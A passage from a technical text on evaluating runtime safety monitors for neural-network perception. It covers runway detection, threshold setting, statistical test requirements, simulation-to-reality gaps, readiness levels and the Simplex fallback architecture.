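| Damage | Detector wrong | Errors the OOD monitor caught | Correct outputs the OOD monitor rejected | Errors the OMS monitor caught |
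|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% | 12% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |

Once images differ enough from the training images, the OOD monitor rejects nearly all of them. This is the right response to heavy noise, where four in five of the detector's outputs are wrong, and the monitor did far better there than on ordinary images. But it also rejects nearly all images in heavy fog, where the detector is still right 71% of the time. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because images this degraded are rare in practice.

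Moderate damage is more worrying. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the OOD monitor missed 84% of the errors and rejected correct outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones. The OMS monitor did no better. A safety analysis that relied on the heavy-noise result would not reveal this weakness.

### Why a good OOD score can mislead

Many published monitors have excellent scores for telling unusual images from normal ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such scores predict how well a monitor catches errors. It paired each of three standard sets of small images with nine sets of unusual ones. Three contained objects that the network had no category for, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered by an attacker. Using two network designs for each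 pairing gave 54 scenarios.

The researchers first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was easy because they knew which images came from which set. It rejected every unusual image and accepted every normal one. Even in its best case, with unknown objects, it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on normal images. With damaged or attacked images it missed more, and it also rejected many correct outputs.

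They then compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios. The ranking by OOD score differed from the ranking by errors caught. One of the six, Outside-the-Box, uses the same idea as the box monitor in the runway experiment. It was clearly the most cautious when the researchers counted the network's errors, but the OOD scores did not show this.

The score also depends on which images the test set's builder counts as "out of distribution". One of the networks classified 94% of the test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38% as the researchers brightened the images in steps. No step is the obvious point at which an image becomes out of distribution, so the builder has to choose one. It is usually much easier to decide whether an output is wrong.

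### Setting the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and the team has to choose the threshold above which the monitor rejects an output. Research papers often report the AUROC instead, which doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct output. A high AUROC means that a good threshold probably exists, but an engineer still has to find it before the system encounters its operating conditions.

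Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how much this matters. They set thresholds for 24 monitors and tested each against nine threats, such as blur, unfamiliar objects and attacks. For each of the 216 combinations they chose the threshold in four ways, using:

1. normal images only;
2. normal images and examples of the threat in the test;
3. normal images and examples of the eight other threats;
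4. normal images and examples of all nine threats.

The second way worked best, which is unsurprising. Many published evaluations give the monitor the same advantage by splitting one dataset in two, tuning on the first half and testing on the second. This is a problem for monitors meant to catch unexpected situations, because the test data resembles the data they were tuned on.

Adding a broad mixture of other threats did not solve the problem because the mixture was too varied. Some of its images looked very strange but caused no error, while others looked normal but caused one, so the scores for correct and incorrect outputs overlapped. For a team that does not know what threat to expect, the method that worked best was to use only normal images and choose the threshold with the highest *g-mean*, the square root of (share of errors caught × share of correct outputs accepted).

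The formula used to pick the threshold also matters. The researchers first used the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 trials the resulting monitor rejected every test image. Balancing the numbers of right and wrong outputs reduced this problem. After balancing, F1 produced more cautious monitors than the g-mean did.

Neither formula reflects a safety requirement, because both weigh missed errors against false alarms at a ratio that nobody derived from the hazards. A project with a requirement like the one for the runway detector would first decide the permitted miss rate, then set the threshold to meet it, and then check whether the false alarms are tolerable. The final test would need new data, because a threshold tuned on the test images will seem more effective than it is.

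### From single images to accidents

Using rates per image treats every error as equally dangerous and every rejection as equally disruptive. Guerin and colleagues originally defined the three measures more broadly. Safety gain is the improvement in the safety of everything that happens after an output, averaged over the situations the system will meet. Residual hazard is the remaining gap in safety compared with a system that has perfect perception, and availability cost is the loss of progress on the mission. These quantities usually can't be calculated exactly, but a simulator can estimate them.

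The researchers tried this with a simulated car that brakes when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. Its monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if a detection appeared too suddenly. They ran the scene 53 times with different kinds of image damage:

| What the researchers counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
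| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors in individual images and raised few false alarms. But it prevented only half of the collisions and cut driving time by 80%, which made the car nearly useless. The car stopped for good at the first alarm, so a false alarm early in a run ended the run. A real car could set off again and lose less driving time. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes the safety figures better than a real car's would be.

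False alarms can also reduce safety, as emergency drone landing shows. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) built a system for emergency landings in cities. A neural network labels each part of the drone's camera image as road, building, tree, grass and so on. The software then picks circular landing zones without roads, cars or buildings and ranks them. A monitor checks the zones in order, starting with the best, until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, possibly above a road.

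The network first processed a reduced copy of the image, because the full image would have taken about a minute. The basic monitor then ran the same network again on a small part of the image at full resolution. A stricter version also rejected a zone if the network was uncertain between a safe label and a dangerous one. On 70 undamaged images, the stricter version caught 90% of the unsafe zones and rejected 19% of the safe ones, compared with 82% and 11% for the basic monitor. By the usual reasoning, the stricter version should have been safer.

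The researchers scored each place where the drone would land from 0 for the safest to 1 for any zone that contained a road, car or building. The network's first choice was on average 0.50 better than opening the parachute on the spot. The basic monitor improved this by another 0.144, but the stricter one only by 0.122. When the researchers simulated a camera fault that shifts pixels, the improvement fell from 0.134 to 0.053. Each safe zone that the stricter monitor rejected made the drone more likely to use a worse zone or the parachute. The exception was artificially brightened images, where the stricter monitor helped. With 70 images, the small differences may be due to chance, but the mechanism is clear enough. The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback, so nobody can judge a monitor without considering its fallback.

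### Errors that the detector and monitor share

The formula for undetected errors requires the monitor's miss rate on the errors that will occur in service, and a miss rate measured on other errors can be badly wrong. In the runway experiment, the OOD monitor missed none of the errors in heavy noise but 80% of those on the ordinary test images. Multiplying the 20.2% error rate on ordinary images by the miss rate from heavy noise would give a residual hazard of zero, when the true figure was 16.1%.

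The same caution applies to several monitors used in series. On the ordinary images, the ODD, OOD and OMS monitors missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the errors. If their misses were independent, all three would miss 0.77 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 49% of the errors, and all three actually missed 52%. The two figures are close, but this detector fails on one image in five, so the result does not show that the monitors would stay independent for very rare errors.

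The NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why for ordinary software, using the example of backup programs written by separate teams. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, because both teams misunderstood the same unusual case. A test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal a single joint failure. The engineers would conclude that the programs were independent and overestimate the average time between joint failures a thousandfold.

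Real programs share mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A detector and its monitor have even more in common if they use the same camera and training images. Experiments can reveal such dependence when failures are frequent, but they cannot rule it out when failures are too rare to observe.

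### How many tests are enough

A team can avoid the assumption of independence by measuring the monitor's misses on the detector's actual errors. Suppose the monitor misses a share p of them, and the team tests it on n independent errors. The chance of seeing no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a clean test is good evidence that the miss rate is lower than p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

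p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

So zero failures in n trials show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The required numbers grow quickly:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The monitor misses at most 1 error in 10,000 | 30,000 detector errors, all caught |
| The monitor misses at most 1 error in 100,000 | 300,000 detector errors, all caught |
| The system fails at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours without a failure |

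The first row is the example requirement for the runway detector. If the detector errs on one approach in 1,000, the team needs 30 million approaches to collect 30,000 errors. The second row requires 300,000 errors, which takes 300 million approaches, and if the monitor misses one of them, the number of errors required rises to about 474,000. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly the hours that the third row requires.

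By comparison, the runway test set contained about 447 errors. Even if the monitors had caught them all, the rule would still allow a miss rate of up to 0.7%. That limit is optimistic, because images of the same runway resemble each other and are not independent trials. Counting each of the 79 runways as one trial would give a limit of about 4%.

The trials also have to be representative. A team that produces errors by adding noise to images learns little about the errors that glare or worn paint will cause.

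False alarms are easier to measure because they are more common. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 0.1% of images produces 36 false alarms an hour, so a few hours of operation will reveal the problem. It can be difficult, though, to tell which alarms were false. If a monitor makes a car brake and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. The vehicle therefore needs to record enough data for a replay, and the result still depends on how the replay models other drivers' reactions.

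Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten the test times and found none that worked for flight control. Testing more copies at once does not save enough time. For a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take over a million years to appear on one copy and 114 years on 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not help either. For one program, a fitted trend predicted that the developers would need to fix 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

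Faster-than-real-time testing is more promising for systems that rarely receive inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day could pass in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so tests of that length would save no time. Landing falls between the two, with one approach per flight. At 77 seconds per approach, 1,000 computers running a simulator at normal speed could complete 300 million approaches in about nine months. That number of tests is feasible, provided that the simulated errors resemble real ones.

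Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), which argues that the required dependability is often higher than anyone can demonstrate. Standards have not fully resolved this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but another part states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

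*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that measurement is still possible in at least some meaningful cases, and that developers who only follow a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce risk. This seems right for monitors. Nobody can test a system to one failure in a billion hours, but about 300 errors are enough to test whether a monitor misses more than 1% of them. A team can therefore test a monitor against its target if the architecture requires only this miss rate and relies on independent sensors or a pilot to reduce the remaining risk.

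### Adding prior evidence

The 3/n rule does not use anything the team knew before the test, such as the results of earlier tests or the record of similar monitors. *Bayesian inference* expresses this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But a test without failures carries little information, so the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that unsupported assumptions in the prior can make the reasoning dangerously unsound.

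Their remedy is *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% sure that the monitor misses at most one error in a million". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. If a is the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and b is the higher rate that the test has to rule out, then after n trials without a failure the assessor can claim a confidence of at least

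a(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ ].

The first term in the denominator represents a monitor that is barely as good as the assessor believed, and the second represents one that is slightly too bad to accept. As n grows, the second term shrinks faster.

If a = 0.9, ε = 1 in a million and b = 1 in 100,000, the monitor must catch about 83,000 errors without a miss to reach 95% confidence, compared with 300,000 under the 3/n rule. If the assessor is only 50% sure at the start, the number rises to about 327,000 and the advantage disappears. The saving comes entirely from the assessor's initial confidence in a claim ten times stronger than the one the test is meant to establish. That confidence may be reasonable for a well-understood program with a long record, but a new kind of learned monitor rarely has such a record.

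Salako and Muhammad extended the method to safety monitors in cars and found that a single failure can undo a great deal of evidence. In one of their examples, a monitor fails once after roughly 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed needs about 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who can tell from the log whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm may need about 10 trillion more.

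Knowing the type of each failure can make it harder to establish confidence in a monitor, because a good monitor might make almost no errors of one type. A failure of that type is strong evidence that the monitor was never good and that its long run of successes was luck. No number of further successes restores confidence without evidence that even a good monitor sometimes makes each type of error. Someone relying on a log that omits failure types would miss this possibility and judge the monitor safer than the evidence supports.

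Long runs without failure can also mislead. The formula treats every decision as independent, but a car may drive for weeks in the same good weather. Salako and Muhammad also modelled an assessor with some doubt about independence. As successes accumulated, this assessor's confidence first rose and then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures could mean the car had stayed in easy conditions.

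These calculations apply to one version of the software in one environment. A retrained detector may make different errors, so the team has to measure the monitor's miss rate again or justify reusing the old evidence.

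## Judging how far simulation evidence carries over to real operation

Dario and colleagues tested the runway monitors only on synthetic images. Their dataset also contains footage of real landings, but they left it out because the detector had been trained on synthetic images and would have needed adapting first. Every rate in the experiment therefore comes from synthetic images, and a team that wants to rely on those rates has to show that real landings would give similar ones.

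Engineers call the difference between a simulated test and its real counterpart the *reality gap*. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because the system passes tests it would fail in reality. Flaws in a simulator can also produce failures that never happen in reality, and engineers then spend time fixing the wrong thing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap. About three quarters of them propose ways to narrow it. Only 61 measure more than one kind of difference, such as sensor readings and collisions, so it often remains unclear whether a more realistic picture also gives a more accurate test result.

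### Technology readiness levels

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) 1 to 3 run from a basic principle to a proof of concept. At level 4, developers test the components in a laboratory, and at level 5 they test them in a "relevant environment", which reproduces the important conditions of real operation. Level 6 requires a prototype that works in a relevant environment, and level 7 requires one that works in the real operating environment. At level 8 the finished system has passed its qualification tests, and at level 9 it has worked in service.

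A monitor that has only run on datasets or in a simulator is usually at level 3 or 4. Its developers might claim level 5 by calling the simulator a relevant environment, but that assumes simulation results carry over to real operation, which is what they need to show.

A high technology readiness level is weak evidence of safety, because the scale measures where a technology was demonstrated, not how often it fails. A team that installed the runway monitors on a test aircraft and completed ten approaches without incident could argue for level 7, but that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence). If the detector made no errors on those approaches, the monitors could still miss half of its errors without the team knowing.

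Several groups have adapted the scale to machine learning. Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, borrowed from spacecraft engineering because they thought machine-learning teams were rushing into deployment. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) requires a formal review at each level, along with written requirements, risk calculations and a "TRL card" that summarises the state of the work. It also sets out how the team should handle its data at each level, which the ordinary scale leaves out. A system gets the lowest level of any of its parts, so a landing system with a flight-proven camera at level 9 and a monitor at level 3 is at level 3.

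*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) adapts the readiness scale to autonomous spacecraft. Its appendix collects other scales, including ones for algorithms, manufacturing, data and human factors. Of these, only the machine-learning scale has a level 0, which covers work on the mathematics and data requirements before any data exist.

These versions give an assessor more to examine, especially about data. But the same machine-learning levels apply to both a translation program and a landing monitor, so a level can't correspond to a particular failure rate.

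### The ladder of evidence

Listing which parts of a test were real helps in judging how far its results carry over to real operation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues divide a test into six parts: the scene and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the positioning, the vehicle's mechanical response and the control computer. In the runway experiment, the scene and camera were synthetic, and the positions were exact values stored with the images. No flight computer ran the detector, and no aircraft responded to its output.

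Tests usually move from simulated parts to real ones in roughly this order:

| Rung | What happens | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The monitor processes stored images or sensor logs | Errors on real scenes and with real sensor noise, if the recordings are real |
| Software in the loop | The full software controls a simulated machine | Errors that build up over time, and the effect of an intervention |
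| Hardware in the loop | The onboard computer receives simulated or replayed signals | Delays, processor and memory limits, faulty connections |
| Closed-course or tethered trials | The real machine moves in a controlled place | Vibration, glare, dirt on the lens, slow brakes or motors |
| Silent operation | The monitor runs on machines in service, but nothing acts on its output | The false-alarm rate in ordinary use, and conditions that nobody anticipated |
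| Limited service | The monitor can intervene, under tight restrictions | How people respond to it, and how it ages |

Recorded data are easy to test on, but a recorded run does not change in response to a monitor's warning. The robot tests in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* used stored runs that ended in success or failure. A warning at any point in a failed run counted as a catch, even if the robot had already dropped a glass, so the time of the first warning matters as much as the catch rate.

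Simulated machines do react. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, a monitor that predicts when a self-driving car is about to crash or leave the road. Its developers added night, rain and snow to a driving simulator and collected 765 labelled crashes and road departures. The false-alarm rate was 1% in normal driving, but only under the simulator's own clean conditions. Drone developers have similar tools. According to *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, works with simulators either in software alone or with its hardware connected. That study used software-only simulation to examine obstacle avoidance.

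Hardware-in-the-loop testing checks whether the monitor is fast enough. Liu and colleagues timed several monitors for a robot model that takes 67 milliseconds to plan its next movements. One monitor took 224 milliseconds and another 776, so the robot could make several new plans before the alarm came. This delay has no effect in tests on recorded data, where the monitor has no time limit. The timings are typical values from a single table, but a safety requirement must be based on the longest time under full load.

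Some conditions need special equipment to reproduce in physical tests. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues found three driving studies that used chambers with artificial rain, fog or spray. Engineers can't reproduce orbit on a closed course, so they shake a spacecraft's computer on a vibrating table and expose its chips to particle beams on the ground. Radiation can flip a bit in memory, which might change a number in a neural network without causing an error message.

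The drone-testing method in *HIFuzz* (2023) ends with field tests that include people. The paper justifies these tests by saying that some faults may occur only in the real world, especially those that depend on which of two processes finishes first, and that people experience a real drone differently from a simulated one. The field tests repeat the cases that failed at the previous level of testing, to confirm that the fixes work.

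Silent operation suits the runway monitors well. Airliners that land by radio guidance have an independent measurement of their position, so a computer could check each box against it after the flight. The example requirement allowed one unnecessary go-around per 1,000 approaches, and about 3,000 approaches without one would support it. Ten aircraft, each landing six times a day, would complete them in 50 days. Supporting the permitted miss rate would still take about 30 million approaches. Silent operation also cannot show what would have happened after an intervention, such as whether the crew would have climbed away in time.

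A higher rung does not always give stronger evidence. For example, stored footage from a real camera is better evidence that the detector recognises real runways than a test on a flight computer fed with synthetic images. Higher rungs also allow fewer trials, so a team normally needs evidence from several rungs to support one claim.

### The same software in simulation and on hardware

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made an early direct comparison between simulated and real driving. They used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of both. Three neural networks each steered the car from its camera images. The team trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the simulated and real cars used the same network designs but not exactly the same software.

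The team then degraded the images in 19 ways, such as blur and fog, at five strengths each. This gave 285 pairs of simulated and real laps. The failures were equally severe in 58% of the pairs, worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Deliberate attacks on the images never caused worse failures in reality than in simulation, but caused worse failures in simulation in 44% of pairs, perhaps because clean simulated images are easier to manipulate.

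An average over all pairs hides the cases that matter most for safety. Of 86 tests that the car passed in simulation, it failed 25 (29%) in reality. The researchers tried to predict these failures from the network's uncertainty, which they measured by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The half of the tests with the highest uncertainty in simulation contained 21 of the 25 real failures. The paper reports the four missed failures as 5%, which is their share of all 86 tests. All four were severe, and there were 21 severe failures in total, so the method missed 19% of the severe ones.

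That result is useful for choosing which tests to repeat on hardware, but it does not show that a monitor's threshold carries over. Uncertainty was higher on the real car for all three networks, so a monitor with a threshold set in simulation would probably have raised more false alarms there.

Later work shows more clearly where such differences come from. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran the same driving software in pure simulation, on a small real car, and in two settings in between. In *vehicle in the loop*, the car moves but receives simulated sensor data. In *mixed reality*, a computer inserts virtual objects into the car's real sensor data.

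They tested two kinds of software. An "end-to-end" network steered directly from camera images and had learned from real ones. A "modular" system found obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and planned a path around them in separate steps. On an easy course neither failed in any setting. The other courses gave these numbers of failed runs:

| Software and course | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
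|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation overestimated real performance in some cases and underestimated it in others, and for the end-to-end network it was wrong every time in the two situations shown. It also ranked the two systems incorrectly on the difficult course, where the modular system appeared perfect in simulation and the network appeared very poor, so a developer relying on the simulator would have chosen the modular system, which crashed in real operation.

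To find the cause, the researchers gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles instead of its own measurements. It then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The failures therefore came from perception, and they did not appear in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean. This is a problem for simulated tests of perception monitors, because those monitors are meant to catch such errors.

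The simulation also modeled the car's mechanics inaccurately. In left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small, while in right turns the error was only 14%. The researchers suspect that the developers of the simulated car had calibrated it mostly on right turns. Putting the real car in the loop removed this error, but the end-to-end network still failed on the simulated images.

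The samples are small. Eight simulated runs without a failure support a failure rate below 31%, but only in the simulator, and the car failed half of its real runs. The study used a toy car indoors, so its percentages can't be carried over to full-size vehicles. Its results for the unfamiliar room are still relevant to the runway detector, which was trained on synthetic images, because every real camera image will differ somewhat from those.

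In two studies, drones also performed better in simulation than in real flight. *AvoidBench* (2023) compared obstacle avoidance in simulation and on a real drone, and found better results in simulation at every comparable level of difficulty. In *LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning* (2023), a drone trained in simulation completed 20 of 25 flights through a real forest, but flew less efficiently than in the simulator, where the trees were simple geometric shapes.

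Results for robot failure detectors look better, though the simulated and real scores are not directly comparable. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failed runs that the detector catches and the share of successful runs that it does not flag, so guessing gives 50%. The simulated and real tasks were different, and both figures average the best results among several versions of the detector. Similar averages can also hide large differences between tasks. In the real-robot tests by Liu and colleagues, one detector scored 89% on plate stacking and 63% on picking up cubes.

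### Arguing that a simulator is credible

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes vehicle rules that many countries adopt, has published guidelines on testing automated driving. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. European Union rules for automated vehicles also call for a credibility assessment of virtual tools. An argument that simulation results carry over to real operation has to cover the simulator's scope, its agreement with measurements, the remaining uncertainty and the control of the tool itself.

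The *scope* states which decision the simulator will support and under what conditions. "The simulator is realistic" is too vague to test. A testable scope would be "The simulator predicts whether the monitor accepts or rejects a runway box, in clear daylight, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway." The virtual-testing protocol of Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer crash-test programme, shows why the scope matters. It permits idealised perception within a specified procedure, so a car can pass with error-free sensors. A pass may be adequate evidence about the car's braking, but it gives no evidence about a perception monitor.

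For validation, the team flies a set of real approaches and recreates each one in the simulator with the same flight path and software. For each pair, it compares image properties such as noise and sharpness, the box position and the monitor's scores, and the final decision to accept or reject. All three comparisons are necessary because a visible difference in the images may not affect the decision, while a tiny delay can reverse it when a score is close to the threshold. The team should report separately how often the monitor passes in simulation and fails in reality, because that is the dangerous error. It also needs to keep these flights separate from any used to tune the simulator.

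The *uncertainty* has two sources. Running more simulations reduces the effect of chance, but a million approaches with badly modelled glare only give a more precise wrong answer. Paired flights help with both. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues mention a method called Sim2Val, which uses a statistical technique known as *control variates*. In its basic form, the technique corrects a small real sample with a large simulated one:

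estimate = R − β (S₁ − S₂)

R is the average error measured on the real approaches. S₁ is the simulator's average error for the same approaches, S₂ is its average over a much larger set of approaches, and β describes how much real errors change when simulated errors change. Suppose the real error averages 4 metres, and the simulated error averages 3 metres for the same approaches and 3.5 metres for the larger set. This suggests that the real approaches were easier than usual. With β = 1, the corrected estimate is 4 − (3 − 3.5) = 4.5 metres.

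The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and real errors. With a very large simulated set and the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. At a correlation of 0.9, each real flight provides as much information as about five would without simulation, but at 0.5 it provides only a third more. Teams can measure this correlation directly, and *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) proposes correlating simulated and real flight records to measure the gap between simulation and reality for drones. The technique works for averages but cannot correct for a rare failure that none of the paired flights contained.

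*Tool control* means that a reviewer can identify exactly which simulator produced a result. An update may make a simulator match reality better in fog and worse in low sun. Some simulators also give different results when the same test runs twice. The team therefore records versions and settings, repeats a sample of tests, and checks after each update which comparisons still hold. Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may use the same simplified camera model.

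### What FAME's 93.5% measures

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) present FAME, a method that turns written safety rules into monitors. They report that it caught 93.5% of critical safety violations that would otherwise have been silent, meaning the neural network gave no sign that it was wrong. They describe FAME as a practical and certifiable route to trustworthy AI, so the figure is a good test case for how to read simulation evidence.

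The experiment used CARLA, a common driving simulator, and YOLOv4, a standard object detector. The safety rule required the detector to report each pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of the car with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images. Software converted this rule into a monitor, a small program that ran alongside the detector. The researchers created 100 normal scenes and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenes, and the monitor flagged 29 of them.

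With only 31 failures, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. The definition of a failure is a bigger problem. The researchers counted a failure when the detector's output broke the rule, and the monitor checked that output against the same rule, so a high score is mostly evidence that the program implements the rule correctly. The definition also covers mild cases. In one, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the detector still found the person but its confidence dropped to 0.6 for three images.

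The monitor's two misses are more informative than its 29 catches. In both, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, so a rule about pedestrians did not apply. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a true pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A car on the road can't check this rule because, unlike a simulator, it has no record of what each object really is. The same problem arises with pedestrians the detector never finds. The monitor did catch a case where glare hid a pedestrian for 12 images, because the detector had found that person before the glare began.

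The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 normal scenes. The researchers correctly note that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per scene. If a scene lasted 30 seconds, that rate would mean about four false alarms an hour. They don't report how many false alarms occurred in the 69 difficult scenes where the detector obeyed the rule, although false alarms seem most likely there.

The experiment stopped at the alarm, so it does not show whether the car could have braked in time. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time, which is promising, but the onboard computer was simulated too. Yang and Wang acknowledge that they tested one detector and one type of rule in one simulator, and that the monitor is only as good as its rules. The 93.5% is not an estimate of how many dangerous perception errors FAME would catch on a road. The experiment does show that software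 can turn a precise rule into a monitor that needs very little processor time.

### A gap register for the runway monitors

A *gap register* lists each claim that a safety argument needs and the evidence still missing for it. Recording the missing evidence before the tests makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect the verification data, because developers may overlook the same conditions in their tests as in their training data.

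The register below uses the example requirement for the runway detector. The results in the second column come from the experiment by Dario and colleagues, and the proposed tests follow from the ladder of evidence.

| Claim | Present evidence | Missing evidence | Test that would supply it | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitors work on real camera images | 2,212 synthetic images | Any result on real footage | Run the unchanged system on the dataset's real footage, then on new flight recordings | Retrain on real images, reset the thresholds and repeat the other tests |
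| The ODD monitor receives accurate position and attitude | Exact values stored with each image | Effect of sensor errors, delays and lost signals | Replay data from real navigation sensors | Narrow the limits or add a sensor |
| Something detects fog, rain and poor light | The OOD monitor reacts to heavy artificial fog but misses most errors in light fog | A check of the weather conditions in the ODD | Record approaches in real bad weather, with independent visibility readings | Allow use only when airport measurements confirm clear conditions |
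| The monitor rejects a bad box within 0.5 seconds | A small detector chosen for speed | Timing on a flight computer | Hardware in the loop under full load, recording the longest delay | Use a faster computer or a simpler monitor |
| At most one unnecessary go-around occurs per 1,000 approaches | 39% of correct boxes rejected, counted per image | A rate for complete approaches | About 3,000 silent approaches without a false alarm | Keep the monitor silent and redesign it |
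| The monitor misses at most 1 error in 10,000 | About half of 447 errors missed | 30,000 independent, realistic errors | Large-scale runs in a simulator validated with paired flights | Add an independent source of position and set a new target |
| One camera fault cannot defeat both detector and monitor | Tests with artificial noise and blur | Frozen images, dirt, lost frames and other camera faults | Inject these faults into the real camera and computer | Give the monitor a separate sensor |
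| The equipment survives service conditions | None | Results for vibration, temperature and radiation | Laboratory tests of the complete unit | Redesign or shield the unit and test it again |

The second row matters because the margins are small. At the shortest permitted distance, about 148 metres, an aircraft on a 3-degree path is only about 2 metres vertically from either limit of the ODD, if the monitor measures distance and angle from the same point. An ordinary error in satellite navigation could make the monitor reject a perfect approach or accept one outside the limits.

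The test in the first row should come first. It requires no aircraft because the footage already exists, and a bad result would change most of the other rows. There is also reason to expect a bad result, since even light artificial noise made the OOD monitor reject nearly every image, and a real camera always adds some noise.

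## Connecting the monitor to a safe fallback

When a monitor rejects the runway box, something else has to take over guiding the aircraft early enough to succeed. *Runtime assurance* combines an untrusted component with a trusted monitor and a trusted fallback, so that safety depends only on the trusted parts. Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes its best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*.

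### The Simplex architecture

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting problem. A programmer has a slow sorting program that she can prove correct and a fast one that she can't. A small, proven checker lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items. When the fast program finishes, the checker goes through the list once to confirm the order. If the order is wrong, or if the fast program doesn't finish before a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list is always sorted correctly, no matter how the fast program works, and usually quickly.

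Moving machines are harder to protect. Nobody can check a steering command as easily as the order of a list, so Sha checks its consequences instead. A command is acceptable if the fallback could still keep the machine stable afterwards. The machine also can't go back and try again, so the fallback has to start while it can still succeed. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
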